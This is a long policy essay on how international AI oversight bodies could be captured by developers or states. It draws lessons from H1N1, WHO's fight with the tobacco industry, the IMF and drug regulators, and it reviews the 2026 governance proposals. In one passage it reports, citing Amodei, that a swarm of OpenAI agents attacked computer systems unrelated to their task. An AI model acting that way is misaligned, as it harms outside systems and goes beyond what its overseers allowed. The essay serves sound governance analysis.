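In 1999, outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir, a flu drug made by what is now GlaxoSmithKline, because they doubted that it worked. The agency's managers approved it anyway. A former agency statistician told Cohen and Carter that the managers wanted a drug on the market in case of a pandemic. In Europe, one of the two officials leading the assessment of oseltamivir, Roche's flu drug, found its effects "clear but not very impressive" and saw no clear proof that it prevented serious complications.

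Experts at two regulators therefore had doubts before WHO issued its 2004 guidance, but many countries still stockpiled the drugs. The official approval of both drugs made the disagreements behind it less visible. The regulators who challenged Ireland's low fines for Meta were better placed, because EU law entitled them to see the draft decision and object.

When there are several regulators, outsiders can also compare their decisions. Flynn reports that some countries ran extensive H1N1 vaccination campaigns and others minimal ones. Poland bought no pandemic vaccine. Once the virus proved mild, people in countries that had bought millions of doses could ask why their governments had decided differently. They could not have made that comparison if one central body had decided for everyone.

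A similar comparison could work in AI. If nine institutes reported a dangerous flaw in a model and the tenth reported none, a journalist would need little technical knowledge to ask the tenth for an explanation. But all ten would have to test the same model and publish their findings, and the American institute has stopped publishing its research.

The H1N1 case cannot show whether a central body gets more scrutiny than a network with the same powers, because a flu pandemic would have been front-page news under either arrangement. A fair comparison would need central bodies and networks that make similar decisions in years without a crisis.

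### How many forums can a watchdog follow?

A group that wants to watch international AI oversight already has at least 17 bodies to follow. They include the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, the World AI Cooperation Organization, the ITU, the international and European committees that write AI standards, the network of AI institutes, and the bodies that represent the network's ten members.

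Suppose a watchdog has four people working on AI, and following one body properly, which includes reading drafts, requesting documents and getting to know the officials, takes half of one person's time. The group can follow only eight of the 17 bodies this way. If it tries to follow them all, each gets a little over one day a week of one person's time.

Three groups of this size could cover all 17 bodies with some capacity to spare, but only if they divided the work. If each group chose the eight bodies that appear most often in the news, no one would watch the other nine, and a company that wanted to influence a decision quietly could target one of those.

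Half of one person's working time may also be too little to scrutinize a body that discloses little about itself, as Corporate Europe Observatory found when it tried to identify the people writing Europe's AI standards.

A central body would make this easier if it replaced some of the existing forums, since all four people could concentrate on fewer bodies. But governments often create a new organization without closing old ones. In that case the watchdog would have 18 bodies to follow.

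### When scrutiny fades or backfires

Public attention is limited even when there is only one body to watch. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argues that voters can influence only a small number of issues at a time. The declaration of a pandemic attracted attention at once, while the 2004 guidance on antivirals did not. Similarly, reporters might cover an AI body's annual summit but overlook the working group that decides how many hours of testing a model needs, even though a developer could gain more from the working group's decisions.

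Culpepper also argues that press coverage helps balance business power only when people have access to the same news. That is already hard to achieve within one country. People would follow a global AI body's work in dozens of languages, and some would depend on media that a member government controls.

Secrecy can be greatest around the most important decisions. WHO published the names of its standing vaccine advisers but concealed who sat on the committee that advised it on declaring a pandemic. The International Maritime Organization restricted what journalists could report about individual speakers. When a central body is secretive, reporters have fewer places to look than in a network, where they may still learn something from the other members.

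Yet WHO's worry about outside pressure was reasonable. The chair of its vaccine advisers said that journalists had subjected members to "unfair personal abuse" over decisions they had not made. Publishing how each expert voted would also tell a powerful state whom to threaten. If an AI panel voted 9 to 7 to delay a model, the developer's home government would need to change only two votes to reverse the result. The review committee proposed keeping discussions confidential but being more open about who takes part and how WHO chooses them.

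Publicity can distort officials' decisions even when nobody threatens them. Flynn warns that officials may choose whatever protects them from blame instead of what is best for the public. A regulator that approves a dangerous model will face a scandal, but few people will notice if it blocks a useful one. A developer with a safer product, or a government that wants to hold back a foreign rival, could exploit the fear of scandal by publicizing alarming but weak evidence.

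Scrutiny can also focus on the wrong captor. The accusations over H1N1 mostly concerned drug companies, but governments had a more direct route into the discussion. Cohen and Carter report that representatives of eight countries with widespread outbreaks, including the United States, Britain and Japan, joined the emergency committee when it discussed declaring a pandemic. WHO wanted to hear any reservations they had about the economic and social effects, which was a legitimate reason to invite them. There is no evidence that they abused their access, but a search for company payments would not have revealed it if they had.

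## Can an AI oversight body be captured while it is being designed?

The founders of an oversight body decide what it may do, where it is based, who may join and who pays before it has any staff to influence. Biased choices are hard to recognize later because the founding agreement is itself a benchmark for judging capture. In 2026 the leading AI developers published several designs for new bodies, and China founded one.

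### What earlier founders fixed in advance

In 1943 Harry Dexter White, a US Treasury official, was planning what became the International Monetary Fund. He asked the economist Raymond Mikesell for a formula to set each country's quota, which would determine its contribution and most of its votes. Mikesell later recalled that White had already chosen the results: about $2.9 billion for the United States, half as much for Britain, and less for the Soviet Union and China. The United States still has more than 15% of the votes, and because the most important changes need 85%, it can block those changes alone.

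Founders can also make their choices hard to undo. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, reserves board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. In 1999 the members agreed to enlarge the board from 35 seats to 43, but 25 years later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

An oversight body's location also matters, because the host country can refuse entry to speakers. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who was due to speak at the UN General Assembly in New York, so the Assembly had to move the debate to Geneva.

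There were good reasons for some of these arrangements. The United States supplied the largest share of the IMF's money, and a nuclear board needs members who understand nuclear technology. But a founder who gets a favorable rule into the charter may never have to pressure the staff.

### From a global body to a forum of democracies

In May 2026 OpenAI supported creating a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses.

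The idea had narrowed by June 17, when AI executives had lunch with G7 leaders in Evian, France. Semafor reports that they discussed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models. OpenAI's Chris Lehane afterwards described it as a forum for "the different democratic countries", which would leave out China. His description may have reflected the audience more than a change of plan.

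Lehane also hoped that common standards would help countries keep access to the strongest models. Access was a pressing concern because the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models the week before. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot compel them to act.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave more detail in the Financial Times on July 1. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), government representatives, independent experts and others would set standards and assess risks. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. Altman cited the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors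 can examine an aircraft or a nuclear plant, but outsiders see little of how AI models are trained by their developers.

Access to American models is a strong incentive, but the United States and its developers would control it. Suppose a member country thinks the test for a new OpenAI model is too easy. If its banks and hospitals depend on American models, it has a reason to keep quiet, so the forum could end up restraining its weaker members rather than the developers.

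### A regulator paid for by the industry

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a stronger regulator. He complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the remedy is a federal agency like the FAA that could block a model's release from the agency's first day. But the 737 MAX showed that even an agency with that power can depend on a company for information.

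Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published a different plan on July 14, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Brokers fund FINRA, but firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and a federal agency approves its rules. Hassabis's body would also have federal oversight. Its reviews of models before release would be voluntary at first, but passing them could later become a condition of selling the models.

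Hassabis wrote that the money should "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need expensive experts and computing power (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Altman and Elon Musk praised the plan, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent".

By September, the plan no longer included government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes a report by The Information that the three companies hoped to launch their own body by early 2027, without government supervision. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were undecided. Unlike a broker in a dispute with FINRA, a developer that disliked a ruling could probably leave the body and keep selling.

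According to the same report, the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

On September 29 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company should have:

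- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks this monitoring;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the results.

The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei described it as only "a start". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, and the text allows that laws might follow. If laws do follow, legislators may start from a list the companies have already accepted.

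### The appeals of November 30

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of one another on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside each company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development generally. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and that the government could block training or release.

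OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Developers would agree on the limits and, before passing each one, show that their safeguards work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

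The risk of capture during design depends heavily on who chooses the thresholds. Downes (2026) notes in *People must remain in control of the future* that OpenAI refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a standard for tracking progress, and concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That may be too harsh, since a limit on perplexity could be strict. But if developers set the first threshold at a level they expect to reach in 2030, it will not restrain anyone before then.

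Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as "chilly". Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since Amodei's previous essay on the subject.

The developers' proposals differ most in who would enforce the rules:

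| Proposal | Who sets the rules | Who pays | Who enforces | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's global body (May) | Leading governments, including the US and China | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly smaller countries |
| Amodei's federal agency (June) | US government | Unclear | The agency, by blocking releases | Other governments |
| Altman's forum (July) | US-led group of officials, experts and others | Unclear | Unclear, but rule-breakers could lose access to models | Countries and companies that do not follow the rules |
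| Hassabis's standards body (July) | The body, under federal oversight | Mostly industry | Nobody at first, possibly the US government later | Other governments, except as partners |
| Standards Authority (September) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Unclear, probably industry | Unclear | Governments |
| White House accord (September) | The six signatories | Probably each company | Each company's board | Foreign developers and Congress |
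| Amodei's legislation (November) | Congress | Unclear | US government, by blocking training or release | Other governments |
| OpenAI's shared limits (November) | Developers, by agreement | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### China's organization in Shanghai

On July 16, 2026, two days after Hassabis published his plan, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) and Caixin Global describe its main features, but neither explains how members will vote or what they will pay:

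| Feature | What is known |
|---|---|
| Charter | An independent intergovernmental organization outside the UN system, which follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance on AI |
| Seat | Shanghai |
| Members | 29 founders, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia |
| Voting | Unknown |
| Funding | Unknown |
| Power over developers | Unknown |

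China proposed the organization and hosts it. At the launch, China said it would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and provide an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. If this help continues to come from China rather than a common budget, governments that value it may hesitate to oppose China inside the organization.

This suggests a risk of capture but doesn't show that capture has occurred. Many international organizations sit in the country that did most to create them. These governments also chose to join, and they have their own aims. Kazakhstan offered to host a regional office, and Cambodia's prime minister asked for better access to advanced models and computing power. Developing countries that have little say in a forum designed by the G7 might reasonably prefer one that invites them at the start.

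The missing details will largely determine how much control China has. If each member has one vote and pays modest dues, China could lose a vote on its own developers' models. If votes depend on contributions, or China chooses the head, its advantage could last as long as the US advantage at the IMF.

### What the United States has accepted

The US government has rejected centralized control of AI more consistently than AI developers have. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. Trump also rejected international regulation of AI at the UN a year later.

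A forum led by Washington would fit this position more easily, because the United States would not be submitting to anyone else's authority. Trump and three cabinet members attended the lunch in Evian. But the claim that governments and companies there were coming to agree on the idea comes from OpenAI's Lehane, so it is weak evidence of what the administration wants.

The Trump administration's later actions point towards voluntary arrangements. At the signing of the September accord, the vice president spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star (2026), *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). The refusal was not complete, because the White House has taken steps, which Amodei welcomes,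 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

American leadership would suit American developers too. They already know how to lobby Washington, while a French developer such as Mistral would have to follow rules made largely by its rivals' home government. Others could found the body instead. On September 22, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of the most advanced AI.

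### Rules that only large companies can afford

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote the argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies that make many small, specialized models cannot.

If audits and evaluators cost $30 million per model, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $30 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $60 million. This difference would protect the larger developer from competition, which is what worried Stigler.

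How strong the objection is depends on which models the rules cover. Axios reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted to regulate only the few models powerful enough to create catastrophic or strategic risks. If training such a model costs $1 billion, a $30 million audit adds 3%, which would rarely decide whether a new competitor enters the market. The burden could be heavier for developers who publish their models for anyone to download, if the rules required them to control what users do afterwards. But exempting all small models would also be risky, because users can remove the models' safeguards.

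The dispute also concerns who writes the rules. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, so it has an interest in the outcome too. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports a similar concern among analysts and former government evaluators, who think Anthropic and OpenAI want to set the terms of their own safety rules.

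Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. One proposal would place outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, inside each developer. Karpf asks who would pay them. If they earned a fifth as much as the developer's employees, many would eventually apply for the better job. If the developer paid them the same as its employees, they would depend on its money. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

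Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Amodei partly answers this in the November essay by asking Congress to require evaluators, but it would still matter who chose and paid them.

### The case for accepting the developers' offer

Developers often learn about dangers before anyone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, one reason Amodei (2026) gives for slowing down is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. If every executive who asked for regulation were accused of capture, companies would have a reason to say less about such events. At Evian, Altman told governments, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

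Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) considers the executives' proposal self-serving but useful. It recommends that governments and civil society help write the standards, that compliance be compulsory, and that the standards also cover companies' conduct, such as whether they give smaller firms fair access to computing power. Google and Meta donate to Brookings, but these recommendations would be less convenient for them than a voluntary technical standard.

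Brookings' models for an AI forum are the Basel Committee and the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Like the committee, the task force relies on others for enforcement. Countries that ignore it risk being blacklisted, which makes international finance harder for them. An AI forum could similarly leave enforcement to its members.

The two changes need to happen together. If only developers wrote the AI standards, making those standards compulsory would increase the damage from any bias in them, just as national enforcement spread whatever influence large banks had over the Basel rules.

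### Would the proposal bind its author?

One way to judge whether support for a regulation is self-serving is to ask whether the rule could force its author to act against the author's own interests. Amodei's November plan could do this because it would let officials block Anthropic's own models, whereas signatories to the White House accord could ignore it without legal penalty.

A rule can bind its author and still help the author against competitors. Suppose Anthropic is 120 days ahead of a rival, and both have to wait 75 days before using a new model to build the next. Anthropic keeps its 120-day lead, which would fall to 45 days if it waited alone. In the September essay, Amodei presents this as an advantage of coordinated pacing, since developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position.

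The steps a company takes without its rivals are therefore better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Both steps probably involved some sacrifice, although outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay it would have needed anyway. Anthropic could also reverse either decision, which is a reason to prefer a law even if the company is sincere.

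The same question applies to states. The World AI Cooperation Organization would bind China if it could publish a damaging report on a Chinese model over Beijing's objections, and an American-led forum would bind the United States if it could publish one on an OpenAI model over Washington's. Neither government has publicly committed to allowing this.

A proposal that passes this test may still not be good for the public, because a sincere developer may overestimate a danger or design a test around the risks it knows best. A self-interested developer may also propose a rule that everyone needs. Showing capture under Carpenter and Moss's test would still require evidence that the design served its author at the public's expense.

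## Which safeguards reduce capture in central and distributed systems?

The tobacco industry's campaign against WHO is among the best-documented attempts to weaken an international body from outside. Lawsuits in the United States forced cigarette companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, and in 1999 WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, appointed four experts to search them. A later treaty required governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry, but their record shows that such a safeguard can fall far short.

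### How tobacco companies worked around WHO

The experts' report, WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), describes a meeting of Philip Morris executives in Boca Raton, Florida, in November 1988. Their plan for the next year listed 26 threats to the industry, starting with WHO's tobacco program. Philip Morris and other companies mostly worked through people and organizations that seemed independent:

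- **Other UN agencies.** The industry saw the Food and Agriculture Organization, which had long supported tobacco growing, as a "natural ally" against WHO.
- **Member states.** Lobbyists urged delegates from developing countries to oppose WHO's tobacco resolutions, partly through a farmers' association that the companies funded and directed.
- **Advisers.** An industry group secretly paid a former WHO pesticide official nearly $100,000 over two years to work at WHO, where the official advised a panel on the safety of pesticides used on tobacco.
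- **Scientists.** The companies ran a multimillion-dollar campaign against a study of passive smoking and lung cancer by WHO's cancer research agency.

The companies did not change the cancer study's findings, but they persuaded journalists around the world to report that the study had found no added risk. The pesticide panel reached a conclusion that suited the industry and differed from the US Environmental Protection Agency's. The panel kept too few records for the experts to tell whether the paid adviser had changed the outcome.

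In Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking*, a Philip Morris executive denied that the documents showed obstruction but admitted that the company had probably been "too aggressive". By Carpenter and Moss's test, the documents are unusually good evidence of intent and action, but weaker evidence that WHO's decisions changed.

### A treaty rule that few governments fully apply

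WHO's tobacco treaty came into force in 2005 and had 183 parties by 2023, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. Article 5.3 requires parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests, but it does not ban all contact. The parties adopted guidelines in 2008, according to Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies*. These advise officials to meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, to make those meetings public, and to refuse partnerships and donations.

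In *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* (2017), Fooks, Smith and colleagues checked 155 countries against 24 of the recommendations. Although 104 countries said they had acted on Article 5.3, the 155 had on average put only about four of the 24 (16%) into effect, mostly through general ethics laws unrelated to the treaty.

New measures usually covered only health ministries and did not mention people acting for the industry. A company could therefore approach the finance ministry or send a consultant, much as it had once gone to the Food and Agriculture Organization. Fooks and colleagues may have underestimated compliance, because many governments reported poorly and few answered follow-up questions.

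More recent evidence is also mixed. Expose Tobacco's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), which civil society groups produce, found improvement in 34 countries. But it also concluded that interference was getting worse overall and that companies especially targeted ministries outside health (Global Tobacco Index (2025)). In Global Issues' *Public Health Besieged by Industry Interference* (2025), the acting head of the treaty's secretariat accuses the industry of a deliberate strategy to derail consensus.

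Interviews published by WHO (2026) suggest that Article 5.3 is fragile where enforcement falls mainly to campaigners, who in Nigeria have faced legal harassment and threats to their safety. Compliance with the treaty is too low to tell how well limits on contact would work if governments applied them fully.

### Why AI regulators cannot simply avoid developers

An AI institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, and it may need the developer's engineers to explain the results. By contrast, a health ministry can buy cigarettes in a shop and test them without contacting the manufacturer. Most governments also want people to use more AI, while the governments that joined the tobacco treaty want people to smoke less.

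Birhane and colleagues have suggested applying lessons from campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* says that these lessons include binding rules for contact between government and industry. For AI, such rules could allow engineers to discuss test results in recorded meetings but bar developers from paying a regulator's advisers or placing employees in government delegations. To avoid the gaps in Article 5.3, the rules would also have to cover trade ministries and developer-funded groups.

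A central body could impose these rules on its own staff at once, but it would need member governments to apply them to their delegates. A network would need every member to adopt the rules separately.

### Money that payers cannot withhold

A regulator is less exposed to its funders if they cannot cut its income when they dislike a decision. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the EU, gets about 91.5% of its €615.5 million budget for 2026 from fees and charges (EMA, *Funding*). Companies pay for evaluations, safety monitoring and scientific advice. In 2025 the agency passed on €235 million in fees to national regulators that do assessments for it (EMA, *Key figures in 2025*), so fees support a network as well as a central body.

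Fees spare taxpayers and grow with the workload, but they give a regulator a reason to want more applications. The European Medicines Agency is partly protected from this incentive because EU law sets its fees and a company with a new cancer drug cannot go to a rival agency for EU-wide approval. Medical device makers, by contrast, could choose which agency approved their products for the whole EU.

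Fees can also come with conditions. When the United States introduced drug review fees in 1992, it tied them to deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues later found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems. The cause may have been haste rather than favoritism, but the finding shows that a funding agreement can affect decisions even when nobody threatens to withhold money.

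A compulsory levy gives companies less control over an agency's budget than fees they can avoid. The European Central Bank charges the banks it supervises an annual fee based on their size and risk, which they owe even if they disagree with its decisions. Suppose an AI agency is funded entirely by testing fees, with five developers each paying €20 million a year. If one withholds its models from testing, the agency loses a fifth of its budget, whereas under a levy fixed by law for five years it would lose nothing.

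However, an international agency would need governments to collect the levy, and a powerful government could refuse. Assessed dues from member states avoid dependence on companies, but a powerful state could also refuse to pay them, so it helps to cap any one state's share. In a network, governments already pay for their own institutes, so independent funding matters most for any evaluator they share.

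### A right to look, and people who know how

A legal right to access models and data reduces information dependence if it covers more than what a developer chooses to show. Before 1991, international nuclear inspectors mostly checked material that governments declared, and they missed a secret weapons program in Iraq. A 1997 agreement gives them wider access, but only in countries that accept it. An AI inspector would similarly need access to incident records and internal models like the one behind the Medicare breach.

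The EU's AI Office has had such a right too briefly to show how well it works. Wider access also means more people handle secrets that rivals and spies would like to steal. Central bodies and networks both need this right, but a network needs either a law in each country or at least one member that can share what it finds.

Access is of little use without experts. Wei and colleagues suggest better salaries, working conditions and training to make government careers more attractive. Cooling-off periods, which bar departing officials from certain jobs for a time, make a company's promise of employment less valuable. There is little direct evidence that these periods change officials' decisions, and agencies do not always use their powers. In 2019 the European Banking Authority let its executive director leave to run a financial industry lobby group. The EU's Ombudsman later found that the Authority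 should have forbidden the move.

Experts may refuse to join a regulator if leaving means a year without work. If 20 people left each year, paying them half of a €150,000 salary during a one-year ban would cost €1.5 million. A central agency could apply one such rule to all its staff. In a network, an official could avoid a strict country's ban by working for a more lenient member.

### Paying someone to argue for the public

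Regulators can also limit capture by moving inspectors between companies before they become too friendly with the staff. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) point out in *Tripartism* that this has a drawback, because familiarity also helps inspectors and companies cooperate.

Their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) illustrates this with an example from the political scientist John Scholz. If a factory and its regulator trust each other, the factory removes 100 tons of sulfur at a cost of $2 million. If neither trusts the other, the regulator insists on the letter of the law, and the factory removes only 75 tons at a cost of $3 million. If the regulator trusts the factory and the factory cheats, the factory spends $1 million and removes 50 tons. Repeated dealings discourage cheating because the regulator can punish the factory next time, but they also give the factory time to win the regulator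 over.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding a public-interest group with the right to see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and sue companies that break the rules. The group could expose a regulator that was too lenient. Companies could capture the group too, so other groups should be able to compete for its place. The group may also need public money for experts. Ayres and Braithwaite call their case purely theoretical.

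The best evidence comes from a related idea, consumer advocates. Thirty-one American states created them over the 25 years from 1970, giving them the authority and money to represent customers of electricity and other utilities before regulators (Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006)). *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller) found that regulators in states with advocates allowed electric companies a return on equity 0.45 percentage points lower, equivalent to a $7.9 million (3.7%) reduction in the average company's operating income. Households also paid less relative to other customers.

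This suggests that paid representation can change decisions, but it does not show that regulators had been captured before. Lower returns could also discourage useful investment. Most importantly, these advocates were independent government offices, not the private groups that Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. Schwarcz's *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs* distinguishes the two.

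*Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the influence of interest groups, so giving such groups power may not serve the general welfare. A group that cared only about copyright, for example, might give up safety tests in exchange for payments to authors.

Advocates also have limited time. Katz and Schneider (2023) report that American utility advocates now have to follow working groups, task forces and legislative hearings as well as formal cases on electricity rates. One well-funded office could follow a central AI body, but a network would need an advocate in each country or a shared one with the right to appear before every member.

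### Votes, reasons and second opinions

Voting rules can stop any one bloc from controlling decisions. The fund that helps developing countries protect the ozone layer has a committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of each group. Governments have accepted this rule, but that does not show that it prevented capture.

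Suppose an AI council has four members that host leading developers and 16 that do not. If a decision needs a majority of each group, the hosts cannot approve a weak test alone. But two hosts could block a strict one, so the rule must also specify what happens when members disagree. This safeguard suits a central body, or a network that votes on common tests.

Publishing records of meetings and the reasons for decisions helps outsiders find bad decisions in both systems. Because the WHO pesticide panel kept poor records, even an official inquiry could not establish what had influenced it. Moss and Carpenter cite Steven Croley's argument that American rules on public notice and comment help weaker groups keep up with regulators. They also cite Susan Webb Yackee's finding that comments from state officials may counterbalance business. An international AI body could invite comments from hospital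 regulators and election officials, who see what models do in practice. It would have to delay publishing some details until developers had fixed dangerous flaws.

A second body that can reopen decisions makes capture harder, because a company has to influence both the regulator and the reviewer. Data protection authorities and ICANN already have versions of this. Moss and Carpenter describe Elizabeth Magill's case for review by courts, which can strike down poorly supported decisions but must wait for someone to sue. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz prefer an office that reviews many kinds of regulation, which they think is harder to capture, and want it to examine failures to act as well. That would matter in AI if a captured regulator never opened an investigation. A review body could review the decisions of a central agency or a network, but it needs its own access to evidence.

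### Can safeguards do more harm than good?

Each extra check takes time. If a review takes 30 days and one decision in ten goes to review, the average delay is three days. But if rivals can demand a review of every new model, each one is delayed by the full 30 days. A regulator could limit these delays by requiring new evidence for an appeal, and could keep urgent restrictions in force while the panel decides. Ayres and Braithwaite favored admitting a single public-interest group in most cases, partly to avoid delay.

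Strict rules can also exclude people the regulator needs. A presentation published by WHO (2025) quotes Philip Morris's complaint that a misreading of Article 5.3 has kept people with no link to the industry out of treaty meetings. The company has an interest in saying so, but the problem could be serious in AI, where many academics depend on developers for computing power. Banning all of them might leave a regulator with nobody able to check a developer's claims. The regulator could instead hear their evidence, publish their funding, and leave the decision to others.

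Saving money on experts can defeat the rules. The WHO inquiry noted that financial pressure gave officials a reason not to ask who was paying the pesticide adviser.

### Two invented designs

Consider a central agency that depends on developers' fees, and a network of five institutes that rely on one evaluator to test models. In the network, a model needs approval from three institutes. Suppose a developer wants approval for a dangerous model:

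- **Central agency.** The developer has a 15% chance of success by threatening to withhold fees. If that fails, it has a 10% chance by another route, such as pressure from its home government.
- **Network.** The developer has a 15% chance of capturing the evaluator, which would mislead all five institutes. If that fails, it has an independent 10% chance of capturing each institute.

A levy would cut the agency's risk of capture through money to 3%, and a review panel would then overturn half of the remaining bad approvals. In the network, a legal right to access models would change nothing at first because the institutes have no experts to use it. If three of the institutes then hired expert testers, a captured evaluator could mislead only the other two, and the developer would also have to capture at least one of the three.

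| | Central agency | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest point | Fee income | Shared evaluator |
| Developer's chance of success without safeguards | 23.5% | 15.7% |
| First safeguard | Compulsory levy | Legal right to models and data |
| Chance with the first safeguard | 12.7% | 15.7% |
| Second safeguard | Independent review panel | Well-paid testers at three institutes |
| Chance with both | 6.4% | 4.8% |
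| Main remaining weakness | Pressure by other routes, especially from states | Two institutes still depend on the evaluator |

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the order, so these numbers do not show that the network is safer. If the money covers testers at only two institutes, the other three still form a majority, and the network's risk remains 15.7%. If the review panel has to rely on the agency's own files and catches only one bad approval in five, the agency's risk is 10.2%. A powerful state could also undo the network's safeguards with export controls like those the United States placed on Mythos.
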